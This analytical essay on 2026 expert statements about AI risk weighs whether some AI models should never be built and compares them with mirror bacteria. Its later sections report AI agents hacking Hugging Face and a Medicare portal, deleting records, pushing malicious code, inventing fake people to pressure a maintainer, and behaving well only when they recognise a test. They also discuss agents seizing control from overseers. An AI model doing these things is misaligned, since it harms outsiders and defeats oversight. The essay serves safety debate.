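Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told her that he had talked to many of the signatories and "they don't want a pause". Some clearly want more than the statement requests. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a personal comment calling the situation a "deadly race" and saying that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.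 Because the statement requests tools, it can appeal both to people who expect to use them soon and to people who hope never to use them.

These signatories know more than outsiders about unreleased models, and many of them would lose money in a slowdown, which makes their request more credible. But their employers lose nothing from the request until somebody uses the tools.

Seven weeks later, over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, the heads of three companies went further: Amodei, Altman and Musk each called for AI development to slow. Two former Anthropic safety researchers had publicly voiced their fears days earlier. The three did not sign a joint statement, and news agencies described their request differently. *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, describes it as a pause. *New warnings about the risks of AI to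 humanity* (2026), an Associated Press report also published by BNN Bloomberg, reports that Amodei thinks the industry needs to slow down. He warned that within six months to a year a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

Six AI companies later took a rather different step, signing an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump at the White House on 29 September. Amodei and Altman both signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Better internal controls may well make AI safer, but adopting them is not the same as slowing development.

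### Letters about hacking

AI's growing skill at hacking prompted three more letters in 2026, with very different requests. In June, the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, under export controls. Executives and technical leaders from the United States and allied countries responded with an *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. They accepted that AI makes it much easier to find and exploit software flaws, but asked the government to lift the controls and assess such risks through an open, scientific process. Theirs is the only one of these letters about particular existing models. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, released in August, mainly asked for stronger defences in places such as hospitals and water treatment plants.

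The third letter came after Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed incidents like the one at Hugging Face. On 13 October, 420 scientists, mostly at universities and including Hinton and Bengio, released *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They want anyone who develops, tests or deploys models capable of hacking to "initially default to airgapping", which means keeping the models on computers with no internet connection. They also propose an international body that would set standards for containing AI and record every failure, with those records eventually made public. David Lie, a Toronto professor who signed the letter, told Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, that the scientists drafted it after talking with people in both AI and computer security.

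The scientists' request covers only models capable of hacking, and the new body would work out how to give such models internet access with acceptable security. This is narrower than the account in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control* (Landymore, 2026), which says the scientists want AI systems kept offline "until they're proven safe". A developer could follow every recommendation and still train the most capable model in history, as long as it did so offline. The July break-in came close to what the Beijing scientists had said no AI system should be *able* to do. Two and a half years after the Beijing statement, Bengio and his fellow signatories responded to such abilities by asking for better containment.

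### The statement about Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and others released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of weakening its safety pledges. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

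The signatories criticize Anthropic as a company. They do not name a model, ask Anthropic to stop training one, or explain what "reject" would involve. Part of their complaint is that Anthropic is hypocritical, and that part would not apply to a rival that raced just as fast without ever claiming to be careful.

The signatories also disagree about the danger. Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they include Guillaume Verdon, who leads a movement to accelerate AI development under the name Beff Jezos. The founder of PauseAI also signed, as did the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who had told Scientific American in June that he saw no cause for concern in Anthropic's warnings about self-improvement. The thousand signatures on this statement are therefore evidence of distrust in Anthropic, but weak evidence of agreement about AI risk.

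### Who disagrees, and about what

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta for years, mainly disputes how near the danger is. He has long argued that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will not reach human-level intelligence however large they grow. They learn mostly by predicting text, which he thinks leaves them with a poor grasp of the physical world and little ability to plan. He also disputes part of the danger, because he thinks engineers can build safe goals and limits into whatever replaces these models.

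LeCun does not appear to have changed his mind in 2026. According to Viltovsky's (2026) Russian article *«Крёстные отцы ИИ» и 400 учёных*, he declined to sign the October letter and attributed the break-outs to ordinary mistakes by developers. He and the signatories disagree less than his refusal suggests, because they also wrote that one could see the incidents as lapses in standard security practice. But the July break-in weakens his argument about planning, since the models found a new flaw, got online, worked out where the answers were and broke in to get them. A language model could also help a criminal hack a hospital without having human-level intelligence.

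Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a more developed alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to reorganise around it. They argue that however fast AI's abilities grow, people and institutions will adopt it slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and that this leaves time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can cause accidents and help criminals, but regard a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing its own goals as speculative. They also oppose restricting who may build powerful AI, because they think this would concentrate it in a few companies. They would rather make society resilient, for instance by improving defences against attackers.

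The incidents of 2026 happened after the essay was published, and they are mixed evidence for its argument. The October scientists recommend isolation and monitoring, which are the sort of ordinary controls that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. But slow adoption offers little protection inside an AI company, where staff can use a new model as soon as it finishes training. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

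David Sacks, an investor who served as Trump's adviser on AI, objects mainly to the remedy. In August 2026 he repeated his charge that Anthropic uses fear to win regulation that only it could easily comply with. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, reports Sacks's prediction that models would have to wait for a regulator's approval, like drivers at an American licensing office, while China raced ahead. Amodei replied that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt smaller companies.

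Sacks's worry is a serious objection to any system in which officials let a few favoured companies build models that others may not. It is a weaker objection to banning everyone from building a certain model, because a model that doesn't exist gives no company any power. But whoever enforced the ban could still abuse that authority.

Other critics doubt that the companies are sincere. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused them of joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was no chance of a slowdown, partly because Musk would never agree to one. Musk called for one three months later, but calling for a slowdown is much easier than carrying it out. Companies are also divided internally. Meta's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but Viltovsky reports that the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,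 firmly opposes strict limits and believes developers can build AI responsibly within ordinary constraints.

### What each statement requests

Only the 2023 pause letter, the Beijing red lines and the superintelligence statement would clearly rule out building some kind of system, and the Beijing red lines would do so only if read literally. All three define the forbidden systems by their capabilities, and none singles out a particular model that a company has built or plans to build.

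| Date | Statement | Request | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Train nothing more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Halt |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Attention |
| March 2024 | Beijing red lines | No AI able to do any of five dangerous things | Ban on certain abilities |
| September 2025 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Bans, still undefined |
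| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | Conditional ban |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Tools for slowing automated AI development | Ability to slow down |
| September 2026 | Separate calls by Amodei, Altman and Musk | Slower development, or a pause | Slowdown |
| October 2026 | *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* | Keep models capable of hacking offline at first, and report failures | Containment |
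| November 2026 | *The MisAnthropic Statement* | Reject Anthropic's attempt to amass power | Criticism of one company |

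## Does agreement about the risks imply that some models should not be built?

Most joint statements by AI experts stop short of asking anyone not to build a particular kind of model. To get from the experts' worries to that conclusion, one has to add claims that the experts never jointly made. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. Experts agree that some AI models could cause a catastrophe.
2. For some models, no available safeguard brings the residual risk below an acceptable limit.
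3. Nobody should build a model whose residual risk is above that limit.
4. So there are some models that nobody should build.

The conclusion follows from claims 2 and 3 alone. Expert agreement matters only as support for claim 2, which is about safeguards. Someone could trust the experts completely and still reject the conclusion if they think safeguards are good enough or society should accept a higher risk.

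The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. "Some models" might mean one model that nobody will be able to build for years, and because the conclusion refers to "available" safeguards, the prohibition would last only until better ones arrive. *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, calling for something much broader, an "immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development". That would cover every model more capable than today's. To justify it with this argument, Krueger would have to show that safeguards are inadequate for all of them, or that nobody can tell in advance which ones are dangerous.

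### What the surveys can support

The surveys are good evidence that experts think AI could cause a catastrophe, but they provide much less evidence about safeguards. The closest evidence is from the Delphi study, in which five risks stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe even with "pragmatic mitigations". But the experts rated worldwide categories of risk, such as weapons and cyberattacks, to which dozens of models might contribute. They also considered only cost-effective measures, whereas claim 2 concerns the best that anyone can do for one model. A developer that spared no expense might do better.

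The 10% line has no special meaning either. Saeri and colleagues chose it as a convenient level for comparing 24 risks and call it "not an objective threshold". They add that small changes in how they defined each level of harm could have moved some risks across it. Their figures also look more precise than they are. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average is 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval reflects only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so the truth could be far outside it if the experts share a mistake.

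Claim 3 is a value judgement. Suppose two experts agree that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a mass-casualty attack and would bring a cure for a common cancer five years closer, but only one of them would build it. They may agree on all the facts, and more research on the model would not settle their argument. The US National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026), a study of artificial cells built from biological parts, makes the same point about biology, that judgements about acceptable risk depend partly on the benefits people anticipate. A survey could count how many AI experts would accept a given risk, but their preferences carry no more authority than those of anyone else who would be exposed to it.

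### How much weight the experts deserve

AI experts read many of the same papers, forecasts and company test reports, so a mistake in one influential test could affect hundreds of opinions. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if each had studied the risks separately, just as ten doctors' matching diagnoses are much weaker evidence if they all read the same colleague's notes than if each examined the patient separately.

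Statisticians can work out how much this matters. Suppose that all experts are equally prone to error and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The average of n such experts is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For a panel of 272 with a correlation of 0.2, that gives 272 / 55.2, or about five. Adding thousands more experts would never raise it above 1/ρ, which is also five. Nobody can measure the correlation for AI catastrophes, because that would require knowing the right answers, but even a modest one makes a long list of names much less impressive.

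The Delphi method deliberately increases this correlation by showing experts one another's answers, so the final answers are not hundreds of separate findings.

Financial and career interests give people reasons both to understate and to overstate the risks of AI. People with shares in an AI company would lose money if it stopped building models, but they may gain if the public thinks its products are extremely powerful. Researchers who work on preventing catastrophe often depend on funders who fear one. Krueger's official biography describes his work as "reducing the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence". Most people in such jobs probably chose them because they were already worried, so the pay may not have changed their minds. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their panellists may work for organisations with a stake in AI. They collected answers anonymously,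 which lets experts disagree with their employers but can't remove biases they sincerely hold.

The lack of a track record is harder to fix. Weather forecasters learn quickly whether it rains on 10% of the days to which they give a 10% chance. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many independent possible disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.01% chance. If none of the first 100 happens, the first forecaster could easily still be right, because that would happen 37% of the time at her odds (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). That probability falls below 5%, the usual standard for rejecting a hypothesis, only after about 300 possible disasters fail to happen. Humanity will not get 300 independent trials of an AI catastrophe. Skill at forecasting elections and wars is some evidence of good judgement, but it may not carry over to an event that has never happened.

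Experts deserve more weight when they describe a mechanism than when they give only a number. Other people can test the claim that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards, but nobody can similarly test an estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100. For cases where people may not know what they are missing, the National Academies recommend combining structured expert judgement with other methods, such as robust decision making, which means looking for a choice that turns out tolerably under many different assumptions.

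### Does disagreement favour caution?

Some people argue that if experts can't agree whether the risk is tiny or large, that is a reason not to build the model. Nobody can undo a catastrophe, but a company that waits can usually build the model later.

The arithmetic behind this is less neutral than it looks. Imagine that half the experts put a model's risk of catastrophe at 10% and half put it at 0.01%, and suppose for illustration that the most society will accept is 1%. The arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is

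(10% + 0.01%) / 2 ≈ 5%,

so nobody should build the model. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two figures and takes the square root, is

√(0.1 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3%,

so the company may go ahead. The experts' opinions are the same in both cases, and only the method of combining them has changed. The median is no help here. If a single extra expert joins the worried half, the median becomes 10%, and if she joins the other half, it becomes 0.01%.

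Both means also behave oddly when the sceptics become more confident:

| The sceptical half's estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 0.0001% | 5% | 0.03% |
| 0 | 5% | 0 |

The arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates barely changes whether the sceptics put the risk at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. If a single expert answers "zero", the geometric mean is zero, whatever the other experts answer.

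Which mean is better depends on why the experts disagree. If one camp understands the situation and the other doesn't, and nobody knows which, the arithmetic mean is right, because there is an even chance that the higher estimate is correct. If all of them are making rough guesses from the same evidence, and each guess is too high or too low by some factor, the geometric mean makes more sense. Forecasters of AI risk seem closer to the first case, since they disagree about how the world works, for example about whether a serious accident would escalate into mass death. The 22 people who debated AI risk in 2023 were split in this way, and their groups' estimates of 20% and 0.12% have an arithmetic mean of about 10% and a geometric mean of about 1.5%.

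Even so, the arithmetic mean depends heavily on who is invited. If the worried camp made up a twentieth of the panel in the invented example, the mean would be about 0.5%, and the model would pass. If the camp made up more than a tenth, the model would fail. A rule based on the mean lets a fairly small group of alarmed experts veto almost any technology.

High estimates also dominate an average of the benefits. If half the experts think that a model will save 100 million lives and half think it will save none, the average is 50 million lives. So disagreement alone doesn't favour caution. The argument for caution is that a catastrophe is irreversible, and it is strongest when waiting would teach people something, such as whether a new safeguard works. It supports a delay much more strongly than a permanent ban.

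### Amodei's objection

Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks this way of talking about risk is misguided. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he recalls people who imagined building AI as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. He believes the risk depends on what developers and governments do, so one has to ask how to build AI as well as whether to. Whether criminals can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how well the developer tested them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Well-made AI may also be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. He accepts that the risks will never be zero, but thinks the right choices can make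 them "very small".

He therefore calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But he does want the industry to slow down, and he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

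Amodei is right that the odds aren't fixed, and the surveys support him. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert thought a catastrophe by 2100 would be five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. The Delphi experts lowered their estimates for every risk when they assumed better precautions. Quoting a single probability of doom as if it were fixed ignores how much the risk depends on the pace of progress and the precautions taken.

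But claim 2 can be true even if the odds aren't fixed. Amodei's point is that a model's risk depends on the safeguards used, including careful training. Claim 2 is that some models would remain above the risk limit with any safeguards that anyone can currently provide. Similarly, careful driving makes any road safer, but some roads are still too icy to drive on. Amodei accepts the same principle when he promises to stop if he comes to think that building safely is impossible, although his promise leaves Anthropic to judge when that point has come.

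The remaining factual question is whether careful work can bring the risk of the next few models low enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts that it can without really arguing for it. Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate", grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he has doubts about much more capable ones. Amodei's own account gives some reason to share those doubts. He says that safety depends partly on how well people can look inside a model, but he acknowledges that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens there, as Olson (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*.

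His worry about authoritarian states is a different kind of objection, because it applies even to a model whose risk is above the limit. Suppose that Anthropic's next model would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's would have a 5% chance. If building the first model prevents the second, the world is safer with it. If the rival builds anyway and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 5% to

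1 − (0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9%.

So this objection works only if the more careful company's model displaces the rival's, defends against it, or gets the rival to behave better. Amodei is counting on the last, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He admits that it works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that this also speeds up the whole field.

### Slow down or stop?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, thinks that slowing down is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares frontier AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see his own hand. He likens Amodei's proposal to slowing to about 50 km/h, and responds that "you need to stop the car!"

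He now thinks that even 50 was too generous and that 85 would be more accurate. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. If six more generations of models would put AI beyond human control, as Häggström assumes, these waits would delay the disaster by 84 days. Amodei also suggests that the law should impose a longer wait on every company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which on the same assumptions would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do.

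The comparison explains why someone might want to stop without knowing the probability of disaster. The driver doesn't need to know whether the edge is 10 metres away or 10 kilometres. It also shows that the two men's disagreement depends on how far the driver can see. With good brakes, a car needs about 45 metres to stop from 90 km/h and about 14 metres from 50 km/h, so slowing to 50 is enough if he can see 20 metres ahead, but not if he can't see his own hand. For AI, seeing ahead means detecting a dangerous ability before a model can use it to cause a disaster. Häggström's fog is probably too thick, because companies find many dangerous abilities in testing. But some models now recognise tests and behave differently during them, so nobody should be confident of seeing very far.

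The comparison with driving in fog is less helpful for judging what people would lose by stopping. A driver who parks for an hour loses almost nothing, and fog usually clears by itself. If AI development stopped, people would go without whatever good the next models might have done, and they would have to keep working on safety to understand the risks better. Other developers could also continue, and a catastrophe caused by one of them would affect everyone. Häggström can reply that this doesn't justify joining them.

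In a passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei himself writes that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI models build their own successors with no human involvement or understanding. He says AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon.

### What biologists agreed not to build

Biologists have recently come close to a consensus against building mirror bacteria. All known life makes its DNA from "right-handed" building blocks and its proteins from "left-handed" ones, and a mirror bacterium would use the reverse of each. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, recommended against creating them.

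*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues for the same kinds of claims about mirror bacteria that a case against building an AI model needs. The first is that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so bacteria built from mirror-image molecules might evade the defences of humans, animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. Mirror bacteria might spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections across much of the living world.

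Adamala and colleagues then consider possible safeguards. Scientists could make the bacteria dependent on a nutrient that exists only in laboratories, but the bacteria might evolve to survive without it, and someone else could fairly easily engineer the dependence away. High-security laboratories have accidents. Mirror antibiotics could protect some people, but nobody could distribute them throughout the world's ecosystems. Finally, Adamala and colleagues find the benefits too limited to justify the risk. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria.

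They never estimate the probability of the worst case. They call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and say only that they can't rule it out. They didn't need an estimate because there was so little benefit to weigh against the risk. If something offers almost no benefit that people can't get in another way, even a small chance of disaster is enough to reject it. When the benefits are large, the decision depends much more on the size of the risk, which is what AI experts disagree about most.

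The warning had an effect. Two of its authors later wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped, and that nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement against it after a meeting in February 2025. But Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* describes scientists who consider the risks completely overblown, some of whom expect nature to have defenses.

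It helped that the warning came from people with something to lose. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, some of the warning's 38 authors had received a $3 million US government grant in 2019 to design and build mirror cells. Most of the 38 were initially sceptical of the danger. Some AI researchers have also changed their minds against their own interests, but the leading AI companies have not abandoned their main product.

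It helped even more that mirror bacteria didn't exist yet. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, contrast them with nuclear weapons. When governments set out to control atomic energy in January 1946, the United States had already used the bomb, and many countries were reluctant to give up the chance to have one. Mirror bacteria offer no comparable advantage, and Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimate that they could be created in 10 to 30 years. AI is much closer to the nuclear case. Companies already sell frontier models and are training the next ones, and governments want them for military use. The models that would exceed a sensible limit may not exist yet, but they could be months away.

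Mirror bacteria are also easier to define. An organism either consists of mirror molecules or it doesn't, and the route to making one has recognisable stages. Kate Adamala, who once worked towards mirror cells, told Scientific American that she could list what would need to happen to build one (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). That let her and her colleagues propose blocking particular steps, such as making a complete mirror genome, while leaving research on mirror drugs alone. Biologists still disagree about exactly where to draw the line. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports fears that ordinary work on mirror molecules and artificial cells could together make a mirror bacterium possible. AI development has no step equivalent to making a complete mirror genome. A general-purpose model acquires many abilities gradually in the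 same training process, and the abilities that make it dangerous are often the ones that make it useful.

In these respects, frontier AI has more in common with ordinary synthetic cells than with mirror bacteria. The National Academies found that synthetic cells have no single accepted definition, range from simple chemical packages to self-replicating systems, and could substantially benefit medicine and farming. They recommended oversight in proportion to what each cell can do and where people would use it. They also found that synthetic cells generally pose no fundamentally new kinds of risk, which many AI experts would not say about AI.

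Mirror bacteria and AI do share one weakness. According to an article in Think Global Health, it might be possible to make a mirror bacterium safe, so that it can't survive outside the laboratory by accident, but not to make it secure against someone who wants to remove that protection. An AI model with published weights has the same problem. The case for not building an AI model is therefore easiest to make when the model also resembles a mirror bacterium in other ways: nobody has built it, people can describe it in advance, and something less dangerous can provide most of its benefits.

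## Which models could be too dangerous even if never released?

A frontier model can do harm even if its developer never releases it, just as a mirror bacterium could escape from a laboratory by accident. Someone may steal the model, the company's own staff may rely on it too much, or it may attack outside computers during training or testing. Several models attacked outside computers in 2026. They caused little damage, but withholding them from the public would not have prevented the attacks.

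### Theft and internal use

A developer that withholds a model but keeps the weights still carries some of the risk. Suppose that a model without safeguards would have a 1 in 100 chance per year of enabling a mass-casualty attack. Its developer locks it away, but criminals have a 5% chance of stealing the weights. The risk from theft in the first year is then about

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

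That risk is low enough if society accepts 1 in 1,000, but much too high if the limit is 1 in a million. Better security would lower it, but only deleting every copy of the weights would bring it to zero.

Outsiders have already gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. Tom's Hardware traces the unauthorised use to a chain of breaches at outside suppliers. The intruders did not get a copy of the model's weights, which would have let them keep using it even if Anthropic cut off their access.

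Internal use is risky because staff give a new model the access most useful for undermining them, such as access to the company's code and servers. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour safety review before letting more of its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic had found it hard to recreate long tasks on networked computers in a short test. The institute concludes that companies should rely less on advance testing and more on gradual access, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue.

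### Attacks during training and testing

Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for the answers to a test. OpenAI also searched the records of billions of training and evaluation runs and found other cases.

One was in Australia, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. The company took almost two months to document the breach and did not tell the Australian government until 10 September,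 83 days after it happened. It sent the message to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it until the next day. OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. It disclosed six in September under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, yet took months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

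The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in late July, during a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but says that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

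The test conditions explain part of this. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, turned off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the models to leave outsiders alone. Internet access was standard in its hacking tests at the time, though Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that it no longer is. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise seem unsolvable by permitted means. But in other runs, the model attacked outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed.

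Anthropic has also disclosed four incidents from its own hacking exercises. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 misidentified a real company as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts, and stopped when it identified them as real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the incident, it usually continued.

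Anthropic first described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It later decided it had trusted those statements too much, and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless about the harm they might do. Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face break-in, reached a similar view of OpenAI's agents. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood thought the agents were chasing a high score rather than following a longer-term scheme.

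Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and has restricted some types of internet access during testing.

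These incidents are weak evidence that nobody should have built the models involved. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test computers had been offline as intended, which is an ordinary safeguard. The incidents are better evidence that developers don't always contain a model when they mean to, or notice quickly when they have failed. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed an incident from January.

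The danger could also grow quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that the Hugging Face break-in did minimal economic damage, but thinks that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. Whether future models pose that risk depends on whether their behaviour and containment improve as fast as their abilities. Four arguments are attempts to predict which kinds of AI will gain abilities faster than their behaviour and containment improve.

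### Agents that plan far ahead

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argue that the law should bar developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". These are AI systems that choose between plans according to how well each would achieve a goal over a long period. The article's main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible.

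People who can withhold such an agent's reward or switch it off may prevent it from reaching its goal. If it plans well enough, it will notice this. If it also has a chance to take control from them, doing so may achieve more of the goal than any plan that leaves them in charge. The agent can have this reason to take control without hating people or valuing its own survival for its own sake.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on tests to show that such an agent is safe, and so should not build it. Giving the agent a real opportunity to escape human control during a test is dangerous. If the opportunity is fake, a capable agent may realise this and behave well until it gets a real one, so passing the test doesn't show that the agent is safe.

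How uninformative the test is depends on how often an unsafe agent sees through it. Suppose that a developer thinks its agent has a 10% chance of being unsafe. A safe agent always passes the test, and an unsafe one passes only if it recognises that it is being tested. If it does so 10% of the time, the chance that an agent which has passed is unsafe is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

If it recognises the test 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only from 10% to about 9.5%.

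The work on Mythos 5 shows the same problem in practice. UK AISI's July exercise was informative partly because it used the real internet, which also put real people at risk. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation safely in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to include up to 16 signs that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

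So a simulated test can still reveal a lot about some current models, though this may not last long. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but they think this may be partly because it showed more awareness that it might be in a test.

A regulator could probably tell from the training method whether a system is a long-term planning agent, but it would be much harder to tell whether the system is "sufficiently capable". Today's frontier models learn first by predicting text and then by reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's four incidents, they worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time, but they don't yet outplan people over months or years.

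The best objection is that capability increases gradually. Companies already build agents that plan and act by themselves, and none has caused a catastrophe. If agents tend to resist control, developers should see clumsy attempts long before competent ones, and can learn to prevent them. Defenders can reply that an agent with no realistic chance of success has little reason to try, so good behaviour by weak agents is little evidence about strong ones. That is reasonable, but it makes the argument hard to refute, since both good and bad behaviour would fit it. Better ways of looking inside a model could help, because researchers would not have to rely on its behaviour. When Anthropic tried this on Mythos 5, the results only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements might not match its internal state.

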